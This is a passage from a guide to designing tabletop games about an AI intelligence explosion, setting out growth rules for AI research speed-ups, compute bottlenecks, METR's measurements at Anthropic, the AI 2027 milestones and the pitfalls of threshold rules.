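When the last row comes up, the facilitator needs a limit, a ceiling or an ending.

Coarse steps are sometimes more accurate than the smooth equation. If new models join the research only every six months, AI research proceeds at a constant speed in between, and half-year steps describe it correctly. Ord argues that real feedback loops always have some delay, from seconds for rewriting the software tools around a model to decades for a new way of making chips, and that the shortest loops improve only a small part of the whole. Designers should choose the delay deliberately. With six-month turns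 and a three-month delay, for example, the facilitator should update C twice per turn.

The same choice affects published estimates. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months. With their k, the continuous rule gives 15 months, because the pace rises during the first doubling of software quality, while their calculation allows the full 4.5 months for that doubling.

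Fixed-size steps make it easy to add chance. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), ideas arrive at random, each one improves the AI, and better AI makes ideas arrive more often. Suppose each idea is worth a quarter of a point and ideas arrive at an average rate of 4m a year. The average time to the explosion is still 1.57 years, but the standard deviation is 0.46 years, so under the same rules one group may get an explosion after one year and another after two. If each idea were worth a whole point, the average would be 2 years and the standard deviation 1.15. The paper also shows that the time remaining, measured in average gaps between ideas at the current rate, has the same distribution whatever happened earlier. A facilitator can therefore start the calculation from any C without knowing how the team reached it.

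### Limits on the multiplier

The simplest limit is work that AI cannot speed up. Suppose 90% of research goes 30 times faster and 10% takes as long as before. A project that took 100 days now takes 10 days for the stubborn part and 3 for the rest, so the whole goes 7.7 times faster. Even if the 90% took no time at all, the project would take 10 days, so m could never exceed 10. If *s* is the part that stays at the old speed, the rule is

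m after the limit = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ m before the limit)

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI progress as both getting more research out of each chip and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do (*s*). If that share falls from 10% to 5%, the same 30-fold speed-up on the other tasks makes research as a whole 12 times faster instead of 7.7, and the maximum overall speed-up rises from 10-fold to 20-fold. Designers can let *s* fall as C rises, and should probably do so if the AI in their game is supposed to become better than people at everything.

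Holding m at a flat maximum forever is generous, because ideas keep getting harder to find even when research effort can't rise any further. With a β of 1.01, each further point of C would divide m by about 6.5, so a team at the limit would slow down abruptly rather than continue at ten times the old speed. A flat cap makes sense if the shrinking of *s* offsets this, or if the cap represents something else, such as the shortest possible time between generations of AI. Ord finds the second case plausible. In his account, progress speeds up as machines replace people in the loop, settles at a much faster but steady rate, then levels off as it nears some ceiling.

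Cunningham and colleagues describe a shorter-lived pattern they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. AI may improve that part enormously, but even eliminating its cost would only halve the total. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs the chips already achieves 50% of the performance the hardware allows, better code can at most double that performance. In a game, this would mean a positive k for the first point or two of C and a negative k after that, unless AI learns to do the other part as well.

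To put a ceiling on C itself, a designer can multiply m by 1 − C ÷ C_max, so that progress slows smoothly to a stop. No one knows where the ceiling is. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a probability of about 60% to an explosion that fits more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% to one that fits in more than ten. Those years include the progress that normally comes from extra chips, so the figures would be higher for software alone. A rule whose fastest year adds three to ten points would fall within a range familiar to most readers of that paper.

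Players should be able to affect m too. Each turn, a team can divide its AI researchers between capability, safety and products, and the simplest rule multiplies m by the share working on capability. A team that keeps half of them on safety from the start then takes twice as long to reach any given C. Researchers who work on products earn money to buy chips, which should arrive a turn or more later. Real companies change this division quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

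Here is a turn with the limits applied. A team is at C = 4, so m starts at 16. The team has put a quarter of its AI researchers on safety, which lowers m to 12. A tenth of the research can't be sped up, which lowers m further to 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 12), or 5.7. Over half a year the team gains 2.9 points and reaches C = 6.9. Without the safety work, m would have been 6.4, so that work slowed the team by only about a tenth. The limits also make long turns less of a problem. At C = 6.9 the reduced m is about 9, which is less than double the 5.7 used for this turn, so the turn doesn't need to be split into smaller steps.

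### Would a shortage of chips stop the explosion?

The most debated limit is compute for experiments. The loop rests on the assumption that more AI researchers means more research, but researchers need chips to test their ideas. Sceptics think that a million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts numbers on this objection before arguing against it. It borrows a formula from economics in which two inputs, here thinking and compute, combine to produce research. A parameter called ρ (rho) sets how well one can replace the other. With equal weights on the two inputs and compute held fixed, it gives a top speed for research, however many AI researchers there are and however clever they are:

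| ρ | Highest possible m |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 0 | no limit |

Economists' estimates for labour and capital in other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives top speeds between about 2 and 100. The research group Epoch AI cited an estimate of about −0.4 for American manufacturing, which would cap m at 6.

Forethought replies that these estimates come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment changed by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Forethought also finds the low top speeds implausible, since unlimited thinking could go into designing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping failures early. It concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that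 within this range the bottleneck makes little difference early on.

The first two replies are strong reasons not to trust the manufacturing figures, but they don't show what the right figure is. The claim about early stages understates how much ρ matters in a game. With 1,000 times as much thinking, the formula gives an m of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if ρ is 0, so a year's progress takes five weeks in the first case and eleven days in the second.

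A more basic disagreement is over whether better software reduces the compute needed for each useful experiment. In Forethought's view, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many useful experiments, so thinking and experiments both grow with A and the loop works as before. But the useful experiments may be the ones close in size to the largest training runs. In that case, more efficient software lets the company train a larger model and run larger experiments, but the number of large experiments it can run stays the same.

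Forethought has a good argument against this second possibility. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, but algorithms kept improving. However, compute also grew rapidly during those years, which weakens the argument. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms have helped most at large scale, and they sketch an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until someone builds a bigger computer. They also give an obvious alternative explanation for the evidence: people looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they knew the scale was coming. Past data can't settle the question because nobody has yet observed AI research continuing for years on a fixed stock of chips.

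Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they examined how the ratio of compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. A software-only explosion is possible if the elasticity is above 1, but otherwise requires ideas to get easier to find over time, which they consider fairly implausible.

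Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave 2.58. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they got −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. They had only 27 data points. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The study is useful for showing which quantity matters, but neither estimate should go into a rulebook.

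Between these extremes is an elasticity of exactly 1, where ρ is 0 and there is no top speed. Under Whitfill and Wu's condition for this case, an explosion still requires λ multiplied by thinking's share of the research input to exceed β. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, that share must be more than 72%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests 70% for research and development in general, which makes k about −0.06, almost exactly steady progress. A share of 50% makes k −0.57. This calculation treats 1.40 as the exponent for thinking and compute together, which may not be right, but it shows that a small change in the assumptions can turn an explosion into a slowdown.

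Newer work has not settled the argument. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, call the evidence on compute mixed. Cunningham and colleagues asked how much AI must help for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up over a period in which its models gained 16 points. Even taken at face value, that is only 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high.

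So the loop was probably not self-sustaining over that period as a whole. But 9% is an average, and according to the paper, the true figure should be rising. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight of those points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

The two sides would write different rules. In the table below, every rule starts with m = 1 at C = 0.

| Rule | C after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
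|---|---|---|---|
| m doubles with each point, no limit | 1.7 | infinite since 1.44 | – |
| Same, but m never exceeds 32 | 1.7 | 24 | 56 |
| Same, but m never exceeds 10 | 1.7 | 10 | 20 |
| Same up to m = 4, then each point divides m by 6.5 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| k = −0.57 from the start | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Someone who expects better software to reduce the compute each experiment needs would choose one of the top rows, depending on how much they expect other obstacles to slow research. A sceptic who thinks AI labour will help until chips become the main constraint would choose the fourth, and one who thinks they already are would choose the fifth. The cap matters a great deal in a three-year game, but the first four rules are the same over one year, so the designer of a one-year game should think about k instead.

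The dispute also affects how much safety work slows research. If progress depends only on thinking, a team that moves half its AI researchers to safety loses half its pace. Under Forethought's formula, with ρ at −0.2 and 1,000 times the original amount of thinking, it loses only 14%, because the main limit was already compute for experiments. Giving up half that compute would slow the team by 43%. Players in the second game can therefore do a lot of safety work with little loss of pace, as long as it doesn't need many experiments, and a finding that "companies neglected safety" would mean something different there.

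If the organisers can't agree on a rule, they can print two tables and draw one before play, without telling the players which. In 2025, Forethought estimated a 10–40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, software alone would produce gains within a year equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. At the pace assumed here, that is about six points of C, so a cap of 4 rules it out and a cap of 10 allows it. The secrecy is realistic. *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran about rival American and Chinese AI projects. The participants argued about what was holding the companies back and had to judge for themselves whether technical claims were true.

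### Formula, lookup table or judgement

All of this can run as a formula on a laptop, as a printed table, or in the facilitator's head.

A laptop handles small steps, several teams and any number of limits without arithmetic mistakes, which makes it tempting to keep adding parameters. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has 33, while METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an alternative with 8. Two earlier models are roughly in between in complexity. According to *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), they divide AI research into many tasks, forecast how many AI can do, and combine that share with the available compute to get the speed of progress. A forecaster may need this much detail, but a facilitator has to explain in the debrief why C jumped in turn five, which nobody can do with 33 parameters.

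A printed table is easier to check and to argue with. This one covers three of the rules above:

| C | m, no limit | m, a tenth of research at the old speed | m, k = −0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.7 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.4 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.8 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 64 | 8.8 | 0.03 |

A table also lets the designer change one entry without rewriting the formula. Its main weakness is rounding. If the facilitator always rounds the current C down to the nearest row, the half-year game with no limit reaches 4 after two years instead of 4.93. This shortfall is in addition to the delay from long turns. Estimating between rows, or adding rows for the half-points, removes most of the rounding error.

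Judgement is the only method that can deal with a player who nationalises the laboratories or persuades the chief scientist to defect, but it is much worse at estimating the growth itself. In the half-year example with no limit, C rises by 2.6 in the fourth turn and by 15 in the fifth. Few facilitators relying on judgement would announce such a jump to a room full of officials. They are more likely to smooth it out and so run a slower takeoff than they believe is realistic.

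It makes sense to calculate the table on a laptop beforehand and use judgement only for its inputs. If a player bans AI from working on its own training code, the facilitator decides what share of the research must now go at human speed, perhaps 30%. The rule then caps m at 3.3, and the facilitator doesn't have to guess the next value of C.

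## Choosing how large the research speed-up should be

The growth rule needs values for the research multiplier, m, but the economic estimates differ even on whether progress would speed up or fade. Another way to get a number is to have working researchers act out a few days of their jobs with an imagined AI and see how much more they get done.

### Two days of work with an AI from 2027

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tried this in early 2026. Thomas Kwa's *We spent 2 hours working in the future* (2026) describes the game. One manager and two researchers played themselves, with their priorities at the time, and Kwa facilitated.

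The players pretended to have AIs with a time horizon of about 200 hours, meaning that the AIs succeeded half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person that long. The best real AIs had a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR expected it to reach 200 in another 12 to 18 months. The imagined AIs also succeeded at 80% of 40-hour tasks. They worked twice as fast as the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, and wrote as well as a junior METR employee if they had the relevant background. The success rates applied to tasks with a checkable result, and Kwa judged the outcome of other tasks.

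Each turn represented half a working day and took 15 minutes, with five minutes for a team meeting and ten to play through about five hours of work. Everyone simultaneously entered what they and their AI agents did each hour into a shared spreadsheet, and consulted Kwa when necessary. The afternoon turn also covered the night, when the agents kept working. The group completed four turns, or two simulated days, and spent the last 35 minutes on a debrief.

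Most participants guessed that they had worked three to five times as fast as they would have in reality. Kwa equates this with doing one to two weeks of work in two days, which is 2.5 to 5 times as fast if a week has five working days.

The players were comparing themselves with staff who already had the AI of February 2026, whereas m = 1 in a game usually means no AI help. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times faster at the start of 2026, and 1.6 times faster at OpenAI and Anthropic by the spring. If METR's staff were already working 1.5 times faster, the imagined AIs made them 4.5 to 7.5 times faster than people without AI.

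### From one guess to a curve

Kwa used the low end of the guesses to infer that the speed-up grows as the time horizon to the power 0.39. The imagined AIs had about 17 times the horizon of the real ones, so the exponent is the power of 17 that gives 3:

ln 3 ÷ ln 17 = 1.10 ÷ 2.83 = 0.39

If the players were really five times faster, the exponent is much higher:

ln 5 ÷ ln 17 = 1.61 ÷ 2.83 = 0.57

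| Time horizon | Speed-up over February 2026, exponent 0.39 | Exponent 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 50 hours | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 200 hours | 3 | 5 |
| 3,400 hours | 9 | 25 |

The last row is another 17-fold increase, to an AI that can do a task of about 20 months. Only the 200-hour row comes from play. The other rows depend on the assumption that the relationship is a power law, which a single game can't test.

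Kwa suggested also playing a version with 50-hour AIs to prepare for the next quarter. This would be especially useful to a designer because METR could compare the players' guesses with their real work a few months later. METR's *Notes*, its running list of rougher research updates, had no report of a second game by mid-November 2026.

### What slowed the players down

The imagined agents carried out ideas almost as soon as the players had them. The players would try a first version within hours and revise it, rather than think an idea through for days. They spent most of their time writing down what they wanted and checking what the agents produced. By the second day, one researcher was fully occupied with understanding what his colleagues' agents had built. Running more projects in parallel made this worse, because somebody had to keep track of them all.

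The other delays came from outside the team. Experiments take time to run, contractors to collect data, and advisers to comment. Kwa sketched a future METR project that lasts six weeks but contains only about eight hours of work by agents. In it, an AI company takes ten days to give access to an unreleased model and later two weeks to review the findings. One of the agents' tasks takes three hours but would have taken people more than two weeks in 2024. If that were the only saving, the project would have shrunk from about eight weeks to six, making it only a third faster.

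A team can therefore produce several times as much research even though each project takes almost as long as before. The multiplier m should represent the amount of research, and the delay between generations of AI should reflect how long projects take, so a laboratory with an m of 5 might still need months between models.

The players' guess also suggests a value for *s*, the share of research that stays at the old speed. If the agents' part of the work had taken no time, a speed-up of 3 to 5 would mean that *s* was between a third and a fifth. Better agents would then make no further difference, so the speed-up would still be 3 to 5 with a 3,400-hour AI. The power law gives 9 to 25 for the same AI. Both calculations fit the game equally well, so the designer has to decide whether better AI would also reduce the human part of the work.

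Tom Cunningham, one of the players, thought an agent could predict what a colleague would say about a draft, or how a survey would turn out, so the researcher could keep improving the work before asking the colleague or running the survey. Kwa expected researchers to start long experiments before knowing whether they needed them. These are good reasons to let *s* fall as C rises, but researchers would still have to wait for a training run whose result nobody can predict.

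A designer should also change the list of delays to suit the players. An AI company has to wait for training runs, but it doesn't need to wait for access to its own models or for another company to review its findings. If the players pass a law requiring outside tests before a company can use a new model internally, the facilitator can restore some of METR's delays, adding perhaps several weeks per generation.

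### Reasons to doubt the result

The result is a guess by a handful of people about work that nobody did. Even people who have finished real tasks can misjudge the effect of AI. In an earlier METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%, as Kwa recalls in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026). In the game, players who were optimistic about AI could write optimistic results into the spreadsheet, and only Kwa's rulings limited this. Kwa warned that optimism might have skewed the number and found the observations about workflow more interesting.

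The game was also too short to include its most important delays. Play lasted two days, so the players experienced the fast part of the work but had to imagine slower parts, such as a two-week review.

Keeping the rest of the world unchanged could bias the result in either direction. The players used 2027's AI to study models from February 2026, while everyone outside METR had only the old technology. In reality, METR would have more models to test in 2027, and testing them would be harder, but outside reviewers would also have better AI.

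METR evaluates AI, and the work of building AI may speed up by a different amount. Kwa proposed a version about AI research itself, the version a takeoff game needs. It would help to play the same days twice, once with the AI that the players really have, and compare that spreadsheet with what they normally achieve. The spreadsheets would also show how the players divided their time, which Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that AI companies track. If players spent a large share of their time waiting or checking, the designer would learn more about *s* from that than from a guess at the overall speed-up.

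### What METR measured at Anthropic

The real speed-up is hard to measure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its randomised trials of AI assistance became unreliable because some developers declined to take part, or held back the tasks they expected AI to speed up most. Others ran several agents at once, so the time spent on each task was no longer a useful measure. Staff surveys are a poor substitute. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May, it thought the company's survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

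The best public measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

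The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which may make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

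When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. A designer shouldn't simply assign this number to Anthropic's rivals. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Unlike outside observers, METR saw scores for models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that these internal models rule out a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, which one could argue for from public models alone. A lasting increase in pace belongs in m, whereas a single jump would belong in C.

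METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest factor.

Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. The withheld material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which a designer would need to set limits on m. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't check METR's reasons.

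Even so, this is much better evidence than the tabletop exercise, because it is based on models that exist. Later measurements may be less clear. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Faster people, faster research and faster capability growth

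In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving only twice as fast. Both could be true, because three different things can speed up:

- **Individual work:** how fast researchers get through everything they do.
- **Research:** how fast the company finds better algorithms.
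- **Capability growth:** how fast its models improve.

Research speeds up less than the researchers do, because it also needs compute for experiments. Capability growth speeds up less than research, because part of it comes from larger training runs, which better ideas don't accelerate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough conversion. With compute on its usual path,

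research speed-up = (individual speed-up)^0.55

capability speed-up = ⅔ × research speed-up + ⅓

The second line assumes that two-thirds of normal progress comes from algorithms. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is unsure of these numbers and considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too.

| Individual work | Research | Capability growth | Where the individual figure comes from |
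|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code output, mid-2026 |
| 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 | METR's exercise, low guess, compared with no AI |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | What it takes to double capability growth |
| 7.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | METR's exercise, high guess, compared with no AI |
| 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 | Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 |

The top row starts from an even larger number, Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that the rest of their work had not sped up, which makes them √8, or 2.8, times as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the method. The true figure is also lower if AI writes longer code to do the same job. Setting m to 8 would make it more than five times too high.

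Self-reported speed-ups also depend on how the question is worded. Redwood Research distinguishes between having everyone work four times faster, having four times as many staff, and doing last week's work four times faster than would have been possible without AI. The first helps the most, because extra staff have to coordinate. The last can help much less, since people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Staff surveyed by Anthropic in April 2026 reported an average speed-up of 4. The AI Futures Project says Kokotajlo considered this survey and other evidence and settled on 2 for coding.

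According to the table, the 12-fold speed-up in the polls should have nearly tripled capability growth, but METR's central estimate was a doubling. The staff may have overestimated the speed-up, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) offers another explanation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to help more and more to keep the pace doubled. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates that a doubling would have taken a 4- to 9-fold individual speed-up at first and may take about a 10-fold speed-up now.

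### Which number goes into the rule

Each turn, the rule adds m times the turn's length to C, so m has to be the speed-up in whatever C measures. In most games C measures the AI's capability, and m should be the speed-up in capability growth. For a leading laboratory in late 2026 that is about 2, with 1.3 and 3 as sensible alternatives. If the game holds the stock of chips fixed or tracks it separately, C covers only software, and m should be the research speed-up, which is about 2.5. Individual speed-ups have to go through the conversion before they can be used as m.

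Using the wrong speed-up figure can ruin a game. If m doubles with every point of C, the time until the explosion is 1.44 years divided by the starting m. That is almost nine months for a game that starts at 2, but six weeks for one that starts at 12, the figure from the staff polls.

METR's exercise can also be used to estimate the feedback strength, k, roughly. By Redwood Research's conversion, capability growth rises from about 1.2 times the old pace with the AI of February 2026 to between 1.9 and 2.4 times with 200-hour AIs. METR expected this to take 12 to 18 months, which is 1 to 1.5 points of C if progress continued at the old pace, so k is between 0.3 and 0.7. The true value is probably lower, because the conversion ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

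The starting m also includes some non-AI progress. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace and everything else adds 0.2. If the players ban AI from doing research, the facilitator should lower m to about 1.2, because the company still has the extra people it hired.

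## Setting thresholds that change the pace

A research multiplier that rises smoothly with C follows the equations closely but gives players little to react to. Players are unlikely to call an emergency meeting because m has gone from 2.3 to 2.9, but they might if the facilitator announced that an American company now has an AI that does all its programming. A designer can therefore keep m constant between a few named milestones and raise it at each one. Players remember milestones easily and can argue about them, for example over whether a rival has reached one or whether a treaty should forbid the next.

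### The milestones of AI 2027

The best-known set of milestones comes from the scenario *AI 2027*. Its supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), defines four of them and estimates how much each would speed up software progress compared with people working alone.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | m | Date in the scenario's "race" ending | Years people alone would need to reach the next one |
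|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's programming work in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 | March 2027 | 4 (15% chance of 0) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher's whole job, on the same terms | 25 | August 2027 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | November 2027 | 95 |
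| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 2,000 | December 2027 | – |

The full definitions are more demanding. A company has a superhuman coder only if 5% of its compute can run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* points out that an AI's weakest skill determines whether it qualifies, so an AI that writes superb code but cannot debug a failed training run doesn't. Facilitators should have the full definition to hand, because some team will claim the milestone early.

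Kokotajlo and Lifland call the multiplier of 5 "just a guess". They assumed that coding would become about 100 times faster while experiments still took time and compute. They then estimated separate gains from concentrating compute on the best project, running smaller experiments, wasting less and testing more at once, and applied a penalty because copies of one AI share its blind spots. Multiplying these factors gave 5.8. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high. They preferred two estimates of about 25 that drew on small, informal surveys, one with five respondents. The choice of method changed the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher about 17-fold, so designers should feel free to change it too.

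Raising m in steps is an easy mistake to make with the table, and it more than doubles the length of the takeoff. At a constant m of 5, the first gap of four years of human work takes 9.6 months. The next two gaps take 9.1 and 4.6 months, so the whole takeoff lasts almost two years. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, the multiplier rises gradually from one milestone to the next. If it rises by a constant percentage for each year of human work, the three gaps take 4.8, 3.6 and 1.9 months, or just over ten months altogether, which is close to their published medians.

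The years in the last column also differ from points of C, because Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a fixed number of researchers and chips, so each year achieves less than the one before. A game that uses the table should count progress in the table's own years and make no further deduction for ideas getting harder to find. The multipliers cover only software, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* puts at about half of AI progress. If a game's score also includes progress from larger training runs, which continues at the old pace, a multiplier of 5 becomes 3 and a multiplier of 25 becomes 13.

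The AI Futures Project has since replaced this model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), whose first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding. The new model put that milestone about three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before then. That reason looks weaker after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *AI 2027*, AI doubles the pace of software progress by about the end of 2026 and triples it in January 2027. Cotra estimates that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, the company's software progress must already be 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz puts the real acceleration several months ahead of the scenario.

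### What a threshold rule has to settle

The trigger can be a score, an achievement or a date. A score, such as C = 1, leaves little to dispute, but it gives players a certainty that real companies lack, especially as AI research skills are becoming harder to measure. An achievement is closer to what people would argue about in reality, but the facilitator has to judge when a team has reached it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, includes the example of models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Tracking a score privately and announcing the result as an achievement often works well.

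A date is the simplest trigger, but it fixes the pace of progress whatever the players do. If they agree to halve their research and the superhuman coder still arrives in March, they will conclude that agreements don't work, when in fact the organisers' schedule didn't allow an agreement to delay the coder.

The designer also has to decide who learns that a team has crossed a threshold. The multiplier should rise when the team crosses it, whether or not anyone has noticed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's stock-market filing. In October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had already occurred. A facilitator can reproduce this delay by telling the laboratory one turn late, and can tell governments only if the laboratory discloses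 the acceleration or a spy reports it. Public announcements make the game livelier, but they also let every government learn of each acceleration immediately.

Crossing a threshold can be automatic or depend on a die roll. A twenty-sided die can represent Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates for the gap after the superhuman coder. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do the whole research job, a 25% chance that people alone would need about two years to add the missing skills, and a 60% chance that they would need about five. The facilitator rolls secretly before play: 1–3 means no gap, 4–8 means two years, and 9–20 means five. Rolling every turn once a team reaches the threshold is more dramatic but adds a delay. If the chance is one in three per half-year turn, starting on the turn the team reaches the threshold, the delay averages a year, so the designer may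 want to set the threshold lower.

Players will try to push a rival back below a threshold. The rules should let them do this to the multiplier, m, but rarely to C. If saboteurs destroy nine-tenths of a company's chips, its staff still know how to build a superhuman coder, but they can run only a tenth as many copies, so they may no longer have one under the full definition. The facilitator should lower m and leave C unchanged, so that the company recovers quickly once it has new chips.

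Finally, crossing the threshold can change the multiplier, the length of turns, or what players may do. Changing several at once can hide the effect of each. If the multiplier m rises from 1 to 4 and turns shrink from six months to six and a half weeks, a team still gains 0.5 points per turn. To the players, AI seems to advance as before, while passing a law or building a factory takes four times as many turns.

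A game in which every laboratory must pause at C = 1 assumes that companies will keep promises to pause despite competition. Anthropic's policy once had a trigger at which the company would stop training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped that pledge, and an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the current version, crossing the automated-research threshold leads to ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic tests of the models' behaviour and published risk reports, but no automatic pause. A game is more informative if players can make the promise in turn one and later decide whether to keep it.

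### How a lead of 0.1 becomes 1.6

Suppose m is 1 when C is below 1 and 4 when C is 1 or higher, and the facilitator looks up m only at the start of each half-year turn. Team A begins a turn at 1.0 and Team B at 0.9. A gains 4 × 0.5, or 2.0, and finishes at 3.0. B gains 1 × 0.5, or 0.5, and finishes at 1.4. A's lead has grown from 0.1 to 1.6.

This gap comes from the rule, not from anything in the game's story. B was five weeks behind A and reached C = 1 five weeks into the turn, but under the rule it had to wait another 21 weeks for the faster research. If B could cross in mid-turn, it would spend 0.1 years at the old pace and 0.4 years at the new one, gain 0.1 + 1.6, and finish at 2.6. A's lead would then be 0.4, which is still five weeks at the new pace. Under the rule, the lead is 1.6, or nearly five months, and B will never make it up because both teams now move at the same speed.

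The error is the change in m multiplied by the length of the turn, here 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points. The rule adds this to any lead that straddles the threshold, so even a lead of 0.001 becomes 1.501. Quarter-year turns would halve the error.

The same rule can also deprive a team of a lead it has earned. Suppose A starts the turn at 0.99 and B at 0.50. Neither can speed up until the next turn, so they finish at 1.49 and 1.00, still 0.49 apart. If A could speed up as soon as it crossed the threshold, it would reach 2.96 and lead by 1.96. A five-week lead can therefore be worth three times as much as a six-month lead, depending on when the turns happen to begin. If the organisers then report that small leads in AI become decisive, that result may only reflect their rule about when a crossing takes effect.

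### Ways to soften the threshold

The simplest remedy is to let teams cross mid-turn. The facilitator divides the distance to the threshold by the current m to get the years until the team crosses, then applies the new m to the rest of the turn. This takes a few seconds per team.

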